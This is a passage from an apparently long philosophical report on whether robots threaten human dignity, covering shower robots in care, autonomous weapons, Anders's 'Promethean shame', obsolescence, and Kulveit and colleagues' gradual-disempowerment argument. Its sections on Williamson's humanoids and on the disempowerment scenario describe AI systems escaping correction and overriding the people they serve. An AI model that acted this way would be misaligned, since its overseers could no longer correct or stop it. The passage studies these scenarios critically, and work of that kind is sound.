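People in both groups wanted the user to be in charge. One carer said, "I control this thing and not the thing me." In more recent interviews for *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities*, Bhowmick, Shahid and colleagues (2026) showed designs for a robotic showerhead to six older wheelchair or scooter users and six people with experience of caring. These participants also wanted control. They strongly preferred to direct the showerhead by voice, which takes little effort, and many also wanted to be able to move it by hand.

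All of these people were judging an idea. Klein and Schlömer's participants saw drawings and a model arm mounted on cardboard, so they could not say how being washed by a working robot felt. People are also cautious about companion robots, although some, such as Paro, already exist. In *Are we ready for robots that care for us?*, 39.5 per cent of participants with mild cognitive impairment found a robot companion interesting, and one said that it "could be like a friend". Only 28.2 per cent of older people without such an impairment were interested, and those who liked the idea thought it would suit isolated or depressed people but saw no benefit for themselves. In *The Ethics of Socially Assistive Robots in Aged Care*, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2020) spoke to 59 people over 70 in Flanders, who judged care robots largely by the society, institutions and relationships around them.

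So the same shower robot could degrade one resident and spare another a daily embarrassment. Letting each resident choose would address this, but only if homes keep enough staff to wash those who turn the robot down. The carers in Klein and Schlömer's study feared that homes would use the robot to save on staff.

### Killing by a machine's decision

Some of the strongest claims about robots and dignity concern weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called for a pause in developing robots that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) raised many practical doubts about these weapons. But he argued that even if they could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average, it might still be inherently wrong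 to let them decide whom to kill. If so, no amount of technical competence could justify using them.

Heyns starts from an assumption he finds in most legal and moral codes, that a human being should make the decision when a life is at stake. That person has to deliberate, if there is time, and then live with having caused each death. Machines can't do this, because they "lack morality and mortality". He concludes that a death that follows from no human deliberation is arbitrary, even if the victim is an enemy fighter whom a soldier could lawfully have shot. When he presented the report, he said, "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He borrows the image of treating people like vermin, and adds his own, a "mechanized pesticide". He also thinks that soldiers, though capable of depravity, sometimes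 show more mercy than the rules demand, and that a machine calibrated to the rules never would.

Heyns does not use the word "dignity" in this part of the report, but he developed that side of the argument later, as Sharkey (2018) explains in her review of the debate, *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. He argued that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to "an object that has to be destroyed", who has no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He also argued that it compromises the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, because they lose the opportunity to make a moral decision. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in *Shaking the Foundations*, and Sharkey quotes its author, Bonnie Docherty, as saying that an inanimate machine could not "comprehend the significance" of losing a life.

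One objection is that the victim is no worse off than under human fire. A soldier in a trench can't appeal to the humanity of a gun crew several miles away, and may prefer a robot's bullet to capture by a sadist. Sharkey reports several versions of this objection. Saxton points out that war compromises dignity whenever commanders sacrifice people for military ends. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepts that the dread of autonomous weapons could be bad enough to violate civilians' dignity, much as torture does, but remote-controlled drones and missiles can cause the same dread. He does not accept that civilians are humiliated simply because a machine made the decision.

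Defenders can reply that the wrong lies mainly in what the killers failed to do. The gun crew, or whoever gave them the order, decided to kill the people in that trench and can be held responsible for it. If this is right, it does not matter that the victim would notice no difference. It also does not help much to say that other weapons have the same fault, since using those weapons may be wrong too. Heyns himself says this was one of the reasons for banning landmines, which also kill without anyone choosing the victim.

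The reply has a weakness, because people would still set an autonomous weapon's goals and choose when to activate it, as Heyns grants. A commander who sends one into a valley where only enemy tanks are moving has arguably deliberated as much as the gun crew did, but a commander who releases one over a city for a month has not. Defenders of the dignity argument therefore need to explain how closely a human decision must correspond to a particular death, not just whether a human or a machine decided.

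Others object that dignity adds nothing to existing law, which already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters or that do excessive harm to civilians. If autonomous weapons can't meet these rules, using them is already illegal. Sharkey doubts that the weapons will meet the rules soon. She thinks robots lack the understanding of a situation that lets a person recognise insurgents burying their dead or children forced to carry rifles.

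Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, reply that the legal argument, awkwardly, makes the weapons acceptable once they can tell civilians from fighters. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross also separates objections that depend on the limits of technology from ethical objections that do not. AI is improving quickly, so anyone who wants a permanent ban would be unwise to base it on those limits. The dignity objection therefore does add something to the legal one, if it works.

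Some critics think that nobody has yet made a sound argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. Lim, in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), says that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Pop's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the Red Cross committee's blog, collects several such assertions, and Sharkey reports Pop's conclusion that people should leave the word "dignity" out of the debate until they agree on what it means. Sharkey herself thinks that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She thinks campaigners should also rely on the weapons' likely failure to comply with the law and the risk that they will make wars easier to start. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, finds the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed,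 but still strong enough to require a ban.

Sharkey seems right that the case should not rest on dignity alone. Heyns's original argument, that someone must take responsibility for each killing, holds up best, and he made it without using the word "dignity".

### Robots that look down on people

Pop also mentions an argument that campaigners don't use. If dignity is a kind of high rank that everyone now shares, then being killed by a machine could be an insult because the machine is a lesser being. Some people fear the reverse, that robots will one day consider humans the lesser beings and treat them accordingly.

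A robot could itself disrespect people, rather than just reflect its manufacturer's carelessness, only if it had aims of its own, some view of what people are worth, and enough power to act on that view. In the literature on elderly care, Leineweber and colleagues found the fear that social robots will get too much power and endanger humans, but they warn that much of this literature consists of speculative hopes and fears.

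People who take the idea seriously often point to how humans treat animals. Humans are cleverer than pigs and keep them in sheds, though most of the people responsible don't hate pigs. This shows that a powerful species can do enormous harm out of appetite and indifference while considering itself decent. But animals that rank below humans can lead very different lives. The same family may eat a pig and pay for a dog's operation. Elon Musk had the better-treated animal in mind when he said that people would become "like pet Labradors".

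The comparison with how people treat animals is much weaker as a prediction. People keep pigs for food, and robots don't eat. Human attitudes to animals have also changed a great deal within a few centuries, while the difference in intelligence has hardly changed, so intelligence alone can't determine how animals are treated. A robot's treatment of people would depend on what it was trying to achieve and whether people were useful to it or in its way.

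Being able to argue their case may not help people fare better than pigs. Slaves could argue too, and Sharkey notes that slavery existed from the earliest civilisations but was not seen as an affront to human dignity until the nineteenth century.

If everyone has equal worth regardless of what others think of them, a robot that ranked people below itself would be mistaken, and people would be worth no less because of it. But someone who believes that superior intelligence entitles people to treat pigs however they like would have little basis for objecting to a robot that applied the same reasoning to people. This is a reason to question their view of pigs, but it doesn't help predict what robots will do.

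## Would people lose dignity if robots made them unnecessary?

Even safe, obedient and considerate robots could leave people with nothing that anyone needed them to do. In Čapek's play, Alquist considers this a curse, while Domin looks forward to it. They disagree partly about what idleness would do to people and partly about whether a person's worth depends at all on being needed.

### Four ways of becoming unnecessary

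Danaher's *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used. Usefulness is relative to some standard, so a person can become obsolete without changing. His example is the "human computers", people who did arithmetic by hand for scientists and armies. They could add as well as ever when digital computers arrived, but the machines raised the standard beyond what any person could meet. People can also become obsolete because their own abilities decline, or because society stops wanting what they offer, as may happen to a Catholic priest where the Church has lost influence.

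The human computers' *skill* became obsolete. This need not put anyone out of work for long. Danaher thinks the harm depends on how fast the change comes, whether the person can retrain and whether society finds another use for their abilities. It would be a bigger change if *paid work* became obsolete, because employers would have no use for most people, whatever they had learned.

A person can also lose a *role in other people's lives*, as a carer, friend or parent. Nyholm mentions reports that some men in Japan are less interested in finding a human partner because they can have a "virtual girlfriend". Public Discourse (2026) observes that people can already order food, take a taxi and form friendships without meeting another person. But it may be easier for robots to take over the tasks in a role than the role itself. Nyholm describes an imaginary case in which an old person falls ill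 after a care robot gives bad advice about what to wear. The family complains, and the company points to the small print, under which customers use the robot at their own risk. A daughter who had given the same advice would have had to take responsibility for it.

Finally, humans might no longer be *the most capable beings*. This could happen even if everyone kept their job and their friends. Most individuals have never been the best at anything, so they would lose very little except their membership of the most capable species.

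Skills do become obsolete, and Danaher describes the history of workplace automation as a long list of examples. He doubts that healthy people could become obsolete at everything, because they don't serve a fixed number of purposes and keep finding new ones. He also distinguishes actual from perceived obsolescence. Employers sometimes assume that older or disabled people can't do a job they can do well, and a firm that overestimated its robots could make the same mistake about its whole staff.

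### The man who hid his hands

The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders gave the classic account of feeling inferior to machines. His essay *Über prometheische Scham* ("On Promethean Shame"), part of his 1956 book on the obsolescence of the human, begins with diary entries from March 1942, when he was a refugee in California. He had toured a technical exhibition with an acquaintance he calls T. Whenever a complicated machine started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of his hands, which seemed heavy, clumsy and obsolete beside the machines.

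Anders called this "Promethean shame", after the Titan of Greek myth who gave people fire, and defined it as shame at the humiliatingly high quality of things people have made. He traced it to shame at having been born instead of made, since T., unlike the machines, was not the product of engineers' calculations. Anders compared this to idolatry, in which people give a created thing the honour they owe to its creator. Because people created the machines, they give the machines honour that they owe to themselves. He called this *Selbstentwürdigung*, or self-degradation, which contains the German word for dignity.

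Anders rejects the objection that people ought to be proud of machines because they built them. He argues that almost everybody alive had no part in designing the machines, and that each factory worker does too small a part of the job to see themselves in the result. He thinks that someone who sees a computer at work for the first time feels no pride at all. Instead, "the machine half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame," in the English wording reposted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026).

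Anders also considers the answer that human dignity lies in being alive, adaptable and free, while machines, however strong and precise, are rigid things. He imagines the response of an American air force instructor who had told his cadets that a human being was a "faulty construction". The instructor would say that engineers rebuild their machines daily for new tasks, while a rocket builder has almost the same body as a cave dweller. Anyone who bases human dignity on outperforming machines at something, even at adapting, may have to give it up when the machines improve.

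Public Discourse's review of the recent English translation describes the shame as a conflict between knowing that we are persons and finding ourselves reduced to things. In the opening pages, however, Anders describes T. as ashamed of *not* being a thing. Someone who feels reduced to a thing still believes they deserve better, whereas T. had come to share the low opinion he imagined the machines would have of him. According to Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, this shame is new partly because a person can feel it without another human being or a god looking on.

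The evidence for this shame is thin. T. never said that he was ashamed, and might have been bored. Anders replies that ashamed people hide their shame, sometimes by acting as if they didn't care. But if silence and nonchalance both count as signs of shame, it is hard to see what would count against it. Experiments in which robots outperform people are a better way to find out how common the feeling is. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects from the left that Anders blames machines for what capitalism does with them. This seems right about paid work, since a machine that does a worker's job is much less of a threat if the worker owns it. But T. would presumably have been just as embarrassed by his hands if he had owned the machines in the exhibition.

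### Joy and the superfluous masses

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He expected computers to approach human-level power by about 2030 and worried that his own work might help to build technology that "may replace our species".

The bleakest description of human uselessness in Joy's essay is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who had written it only when he turned the page. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but felt he had to confront the reasoning.

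Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. If a small elite keeps control of the machines, it no longer needs anyone else's work, and the masses become "superfluous". A ruthless elite might exterminate them, while a soft-hearted one would meet everyone's physical needs, make sure that everyone had "a wholesome hobby", and send anyone still dissatisfied for "treatment". He thinks these people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

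Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to South America's marsupials, most of which died out within a few thousand years after competitors arrived from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. But he added that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in style, perhaps for a long time.

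Joy mostly fears extinction, especially from machines that can copy themselves, and people can object to extinction without appealing to dignity. Kaczynski's scenario of a soft-hearted elite is more relevant because it leaves everyone alive and well fed. But much of what makes it repellent is the elite's power over everyone else. If people chose their own hobbies and nobody could send them for treatment, it would be much less clear that they were living like domestic animals.

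### Passive recipients

People are moral *patients*, to whom others owe duties, but also moral *agents*, who can understand moral reasons, act on them and take responsibility for the result. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher describes how people's moral agency could weaken even without an elite or any ill will. Danaher thinks that moral agency, like a muscle, weakens without exercise.

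He argues that robots and AI systems are likely to suppress people's moral agency, and that suppressing it threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation. In support of the second claim, he points out that liberal states justify their citizens' freedoms on the grounds that citizens can act as moral agents. He also sees much of moral progress as a struggle to get groups such as slaves and women recognised as agents.

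The second premise is harder to establish. If self-driving cars only stopped people from exercising moral agency as drivers, people could exercise it elsewhere, so Danaher has to show that automation is reducing those other opportunities too. He discusses work, government and private life. At work, people provide for their families, meet other people's needs and develop virtues. A basic income, paid to everybody, would replace their wages, but he calls it "agency-denying" because people would receive it without producing anything. In government, an official may refuse someone welfare because an algorithm flagged possible fraud. An official who can't follow or question the algorithm's reasoning is little more than a "rubber stamp". In private life, software already matches people with partners and prompts them to exercise, which spares them the effort of deciding and persevering.

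The point about a basic income is the weakest. Heirs and landlords often live on money they did little to earn, and this doesn't stop them from acting as moral agents. An unconditional income might let someone leave a degrading job or look after a dying parent. Danaher accepts that work makes many people miserable and that losing it could free them for more important things, so long as robots have not taken those over too. His argument therefore depends heavily on what happens in private life.

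In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan replies that Danaher has shown that a temptation exists, but not that most people will give in to it. Chan uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Many readers say they would refuse to plug in because they want to live their own lives and have real traits of character. Chan thinks many people would refuse to let an AI assistant run their lives for the same reasons.

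But Nozick's readers face a single dramatic decision, whereas people hand tasks over to an assistant gradually. They might start by letting it choose the route home and, years later, let it write a message of condolence. Chan admits that people who intend to resist might still give in, but says Danaher must show that most would. That is a fair demand, and without such evidence Danaher has identified a serious risk but can't predict that most people will give in.

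Even if the prediction came true, people would not lose their equal worth. Danaher says that robots can't take away anyone's status as a moral agent. And a moral patient, however passive, is by definition someone whom others have duties to.

### The argument from usefulness

People who say that robots will take away human dignity by making people unnecessary seem to have in mind an argument like this:

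1. A person has dignity only if they contribute something that others need, or excel at something.
2. Robots will contribute more than people do, and will excel them at everything.
3. So people will lose their dignity.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because people can contribute without being the best at what they do. A village doctor still contributes after a better doctor opens a practice nearby, as long as there are enough patients for both. To support the conclusion, the second premise would have to be the much stronger claim that robots will meet every need so completely that nothing anyone does makes a difference.

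Excelling means doing better than others, but it matters who those others are. Hardly anybody would have dignity now if it required being the best in the world at something. If doing well among other people is enough, robots wouldn't take it away. Chess computers have long been able to beat every human player, yet people still work hard at chess, enter tournaments and admire the winners.

The first premise is harder to defend. Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, whereas anything with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. On this view, an employer who replaces a man with a robot has found an equivalent only for his labour, since the man himself has none.

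A newborn baby does nothing useful and excels at nothing, but even people who aren't persuaded by Kant don't think this makes it acceptable to treat the baby as a thing. The same is true of people who are too ill to work, including those in a persistent vegetative state, whom Danaher gives as a rare example of people who may be obsolete in general.

Some babies are born with illnesses that will kill them within weeks, and doctors and nurses owe them as much respect as anyone else. Defenders of the first premise can't explain this by saying that babies will contribute later and that most sick people contributed earlier. Saying that dying babies contribute by being loved doesn't help either, because an abandoned baby would then be worth less than one with devoted parents.

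These cases are also a problem for Kant, who based dignity on the capacity for rational moral action. A newborn baby does not yet have this capacity, and some people never will. Philosophers disagree about how to repair his account, or whether to replace it with one based on being human. These disagreements don't support the argument from usefulness, because the same babies and patients are a bigger problem for the view that dignity has to be earned.

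### What unneeded people could still lose

It would not be much comfort to a redundant welder to hear that his worth was above all price. He might agree and still feel worthless. A better version of the argument accepts that equal worth is safe, and concerns status and the sense of dignity:

1. Most people find it hard to respect themselves unless others value what they do.
2. At present, people mostly value one another for being needed, especially at work.
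3. If robots make most people unnecessary, many will therefore lose the respect of others, and with it their self-respect, unless societies find something else to value.

This argument is much harder to dismiss. Its first premise resembles a claim by the philosopher John Rawls, who thought self-respect was perhaps the most important good that a just society should make available to its members. The argument also applies even if robots can't replace people, because perceived obsolescence would be enough. A woman whose manager wrongly believes that a robot could do her job still loses the manager's respect.

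The weak point is the second premise, which describes a custom. A man who retires at 66 and a man who loses his job to a robot at 50 both have no employer who needs them. People celebrate the first man's retirement but advise the second on finding another job, because they have different ideas about what men of those ages should be doing. Customs were also very different when dignity still meant rank, and the people with the most dignity often did no paid work.

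If stigma depends on custom, it might fade once hardly anyone had a job, because being out of work would no longer set a person apart. The worst period might then come earlier, when robots have replaced some people but their neighbours still go to work. Danaher's point about the pace of change supports this, since a society's views about what deserves respect take time to change.

Changing customs would not prevent all such shame. Nobody looked down on T. for having clumsy hands, and he could have been ashamed of them even in a society that never mentioned work. A group that values what people do, such as a choir or a chess club, might help. Rawls thought one such group was usually enough. T. might have been less impressed by the machines if he had played the piano for people who enjoyed listening.

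### In defence of a life without work

Some philosophers would welcome the end of work. Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that society should hasten its automation. He is much less positive about automating the rest of life, where he thinks machines can block human achievement, distract and manipulate people, make the world harder to understand and make people passive.

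His preferred answer is that people should pursue achievement in "virtual" worlds that technology sustains, though he admits this looks at first like giving up. His discussion of chess helps explain the appeal. Companies value work mainly for what it produces, so a machine that produces more can make the worker obsolete. But a machine that plays a game better can't make human play obsolete, because people value games mainly for the skilled play itself and the pleasure it gives them.

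But a game can't replace everything that work provides. A surgeon who takes up chess after robots have taken over the operating theatre may find it just as difficult and absorbing, but playing well won't save anyone's life. It is reasonable for her to miss making that kind of difference to someone. It would not be reasonable for her to want the robots removed if they saved more of her patients. Being needed is valuable because the need is real, and a doctor who hoped people would keep falling ill so she could treat them would have misunderstood her job.

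In friendship and family life, people want more than to be needed. Danaher thinks these relationships resist obsolescence much as games do, because people don't value them mainly for what they produce. But people may still stop choosing them. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow, whom Nyholm cites, hold that a relationship is meaningful only if both sides can feel affection and concern. If they are right, someone who prefers a robot's company gets less than they would from a friend, though they may not notice.

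Parents usually try to raise children who will one day manage without them, and they don't feel degraded when they succeed. But they hope the children will still want to visit. If the children stopped coming because robots were easier company, a basic income and hobbies wouldn't make up for the loss.

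## Are these three worries or one?

A person can have good reason for one of these worries and no reason for the others. A welder who loses his job to a safe, obedient robot, for example, has reason to worry only about obsolescence. The three are easy to see as stages of one disaster because Čapek's *R.U.R.* contains them all.

### "With Folded Hands ..."

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands ...", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, describes a takeover by robots whose inventor built them to do good. The main character, Underhill, sells simple household robots in a small town. A competitor starts offering small black humanoids with a single directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". The humanoids work for nothing, and they soon replace the police officers and bank tellers and put Underhill out of business. They also watch everything people do and forbid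 anything that might be dangerous. They operate on the brains of people who resist, and the patients are happy afterwards.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. One of his discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he designed the humanoids to help people and made sure that nobody could exploit them. This also meant that nobody could correct them. Sledge and Underhill try to destroy them and fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who loses his memory and says he is content. They drive Underhill home, where he has nothing left to do but sit with folded hands.

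The humanoids carry out their directive faithfully, but they don't obey the people it was supposed to serve. Williamson later traced the feeling of the story to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long. The crib seems a better comparison than any tyrant, because the child in it is loved and safe and has good reason to want to get out.

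### Eight combinations

In the table below, "kept" means that some people, no matter who, can still direct and stop the machines. "Needed" refers to the people in the example, who are not always all of humanity.

| Control of the machines | Treatment of people | Are people needed? | Story or real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Good | Yes | A nurse uses a lifting robot and talks to the patient throughout |
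| Kept | Good | No | The life Domin promises in *R.U.R.*; in a single trade, the "human computers" whom digital computers replaced |
| Kept | Bad | Yes | Civilians who live in dread of military drones that obey their pilots |
| Kept | Bad | No | Sharkey's old woman, alone with her tray and her robot seal; at the extreme, Kaczynski's ruthless elite |
| Lost | Good | Yes | Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which Machines that people no longer really direct run the world economy well, and people still go to work |
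| Lost | Good | No | Most people in "With Folded Hands ...", as long as they don't resist |
| Lost | Bad | Yes | Diallo, whom an automated system dismissed and whose employer took him back three weeks later |
| Lost | Bad | No | The robots' victory in *R.U.R.* |

Every combination of the worries occurs at least in stories, so none of them logically requires the others. The real cases are much more limited. The human computers lost one kind of work, and Diallo's manager lost control of one system for three weeks. (That system was software, as are Asimov's Machines.) Every example in which people in general become unnecessary is fictional.

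Some of the entries are debatable. Anyone who finds constant supervision humiliating would move Williamson's story down two rows, and the brain operations certainly belong there. Good treatment may not last long after humans lose control, because sooner or later somebody will want something that the machines don't think is good for them. The drones are debatable because a pilot controls them but the civilians below don't, and human control would probably be little comfort to those civilians.

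The definitions of loss of control and obsolescence also overlap. Making decisions is one of the roles that give people standing, so if machines made every important decision, people would be obsolete in that role even if they still filled all the others.

### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, divided up the fears differently. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

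- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity ("inhumanity").
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant ("obsolescence").
- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that humans will become redundant to each other ("alienation").
- They hope for power over others, and fear that AI will turn against them ("uprising").

In a later paper, *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal describe these hopes and fears as belonging to English-language Western narratives.

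This report's definition of human obsolescence covers two of the four fears, obsolescence (at work) and alienation (among friends and family). The two are easy to confuse. When Cave and colleagues surveyed the British public about the fears, they described obsolescence as machines replacing the need for humans "in jobs, relationships and socialising", and later admitted that this wording had partly merged it with alienation.

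An uprising usually involves both loss of control and mistreatment, but it doesn't have to. The survey described it only as computers becoming "more powerful than us", which would also be true of Asimov's Machines. Inhumanity matches none of the three worries because it concerns people who change themselves until they are more machine than human.

Mistreatment by robots that are still under control has no category of its own. It partly falls under the hope for power over others, since the smarter weapons one country hopes for are killer robots to the country they are used against. The case of the neglected old woman with her tray comes closest to alienation, but she has not chosen robots over people. Quiet neglect may not make much of a story, so stories about intelligent machines are a poor guide to what could go wrong in a care home.

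Cave and Dihal think that control connects each hope with its fear. If so, control might unite the worries better than dignity does. It fits an uprising well, because people lose control of their own weapons, but it fits redundancy less well. An employer who replaces a driver with a self-driving lorry may have perfect control of the lorry. The driver has lost control of his own future, which is a different kind of control that a better stop button would not restore.

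### From being unneeded to being powerless

Even if the worries are separate, one might tend to cause the others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people who are no longer needed will eventually lose control as well, even if no machine rebels or seeks power. They are writing about AI systems in general, with or without bodies. Their argument has six steps:

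1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody is demanding it.
3. If AI systems take over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
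4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. People finally become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

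The second step is the most original. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people overlook how much being needed protects them because they have always had that protection. Governments need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They also need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and kept order with robots would not need people for either purpose.

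The nearest existing example is a "rentier state", which gets its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Such a government has less need to listen to them, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, and claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly wealthy but give their citizens little say in government. They are better evidence that people lose political influence when a state doesn't need their taxes than that they become poor. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions in place when the money arrives probably matter a great deal.

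Kulveit and colleagues allow for both outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence, much like Williamson's townspeople. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy. The first would be a loss of control without obvious mistreatment. The second would leave people in the situation described in the last row of the table, even if no robot had attacked anyone.

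The main objection is that a few people would gain the power that most people lost. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that when wages disappear, the owners of companies and other capital will keep their property and receive the income. Governments could also tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small number of owners, executives and officials. He doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside if they had honest AI advisers. In what he calls very rough notes, he guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, provided that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving AI the right ones.

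Defenders of the argument reply that people can own something on paper without controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend them. This example supports their case less than it seems to, because kings lost much of that power through civil war and revolution and knew they were losing it.

Davidson seems right that Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that all humans would lose power. But his own prediction would be bad enough for most people. A redundant driver has no more influence over a few hundred owners than over machines if neither needs him. The driver has most reason to fear domination by other people, who would have robots to do the work and keep order. That is a more likely result of human obsolescence than rule by robots.

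Another criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out organised resistance and differences between countries. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička admits that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often brief. The screenwriters had more leverage because the studios still needed scripts, which lends some support to the claim that power depends on being needed. It also suggests that people should secure protections while they can still strike.

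### Is dignity what the worries have in common?

Even if the three worries have different causes, the outcomes people fear might be wrong for the same reason. Suppose equal standing means that other people must take your interests and objections seriously. Someone who has to obey machines that nobody can question has lost the chance to object. A care home that leaves a patient alone with robots because she won't complain is ignoring her interests. Unneeded people still have equal worth, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, those in power would have less reason to respect it. Human obsolescence is therefore connected to equal worth, although it seemed not to be when the only question was whether worth depends on usefulness.

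This attractive way to unite the worries doesn't cover everything in them. If a fault stopped every delivery robot in a city, people would have lost control of the robots, but nobody would have denied anyone's standing. A robot arm can injure a worker even when everyone has taken proper care. T., who hid his hands from the machines in Anders's story, was ashamed even though nobody had slighted him.

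The sceptics about dignity go further and say that the word adds nothing even where it seems to fit. Ruth Macklin, who called dignity a useless concept, thinks it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, their ability to make their own choices. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Stahl quotes, called it "a squishy, subjective notion" that people use mostly to condemn whatever they find creepy. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity as a test in discrimination cases because it found that the idea was confusing and had become an extra burden on the people it was meant to help.

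Most of the examples in the table support the sceptics, because we can explain what is wrong in them without mentioning dignity. The drones frighten and endanger civilians, which is bad for their welfare. The humanoids violated Sledge's autonomy by operating on him without his consent, even though he felt better afterwards. A redundant worker loses an income and perhaps a purpose.

A harder case for the sceptics is a person who can't choose or feel anything. Imagine that a hospital uses a permanently unconscious man to show visitors how smoothly its robots can lift and turn a body. Many people would object that the hospital was treating him as a thing, even if he had no family to be upset. Macklin could reasonably answer that the hospital is failing to respect a person. But respecting a person in his condition is very close to what defenders of equal worth mean by respecting dignity, so the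 remaining disagreement is largely about words.

Dignity can also work as a veto. Stahl describes a German case in which police threatened a kidnapper with pain because they believed the eleven-year-old boy he had taken might be starving. The boy was already dead. A court ruled in 2004 that the threat had violated the kidnapper's dignity and that even saving the child's life could not justify it. A court that weighed only welfare might well have decided differently, so the appeal to dignity made a difference here, whether or not the court was right.

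Stahl would reserve this veto for extreme violations such as torture and slavery. In debates about AI, he wants dignity to be "an equal among equals", weighed against safety, privacy and other values. This seems sensible, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that dignity will unite all three worries and settle what to do about them. A veto is a reasonable response to forced brain surgery, but not to every machine that takes over someone's job. If "dignity" covers both, calling something a threat to dignity doesn't tell us whether to forbid it, regulate it or tolerate it.

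### When a remedy for one worry makes another worse

Good control can speed up human obsolescence. Suppose a factory is considering welding robots that stop when told to, keep a full record of what they do and never move without a supervisor's permission. These are excellent safety features, and they make it easier for the factory to buy the robots and dismiss its welders. One supervisor may be enough for twenty machines. Nobody has lost control of the robots, so stricter rules about stop buttons would not help the welders.

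Sledge made the opposite mistake. He wanted to prevent people from using his humanoids to harm others, so he put them beyond anyone's control. A security robot that no government could turn against its citizens would pose a similar problem, because the citizens might not be able to correct it either.

Paying people an income when robots take their jobs would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could leave them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. They call this shifting the burden. *Position* recommends that governments tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. That timing makes sense, but a government funded by such a tax would have the same kind of income as one funded by oil, so the tax would need to come with strong protection for people's political rights. Spreading the ownership of robots widely would reduce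 people's dependence on the state, although owners would still need courts to protect their property.

An income might also fail to replace everything people get from work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary, but a fifth of workers would stay even if offered up to 120 per cent of it. That share was similar among people on low, middle and high incomes, so attachment to work is not limited to the well paid. The offer was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if their friends had all stopped working. Still, the answers suggest that a guaranteed income would suit most people but leave a large minority feeling that they had lost something.

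For that minority, governments could require employers to keep humans in certain jobs. In care homes, this would protect the carers and give lonely residents someone to talk to. But some of the older people in Klein and Schlömer's focus groups preferred the idea of a robot helping them shower in private, and such a rule would make them undress in front of a carer so that the carer would still be needed.

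## How common are these fears, and do people hold them together?

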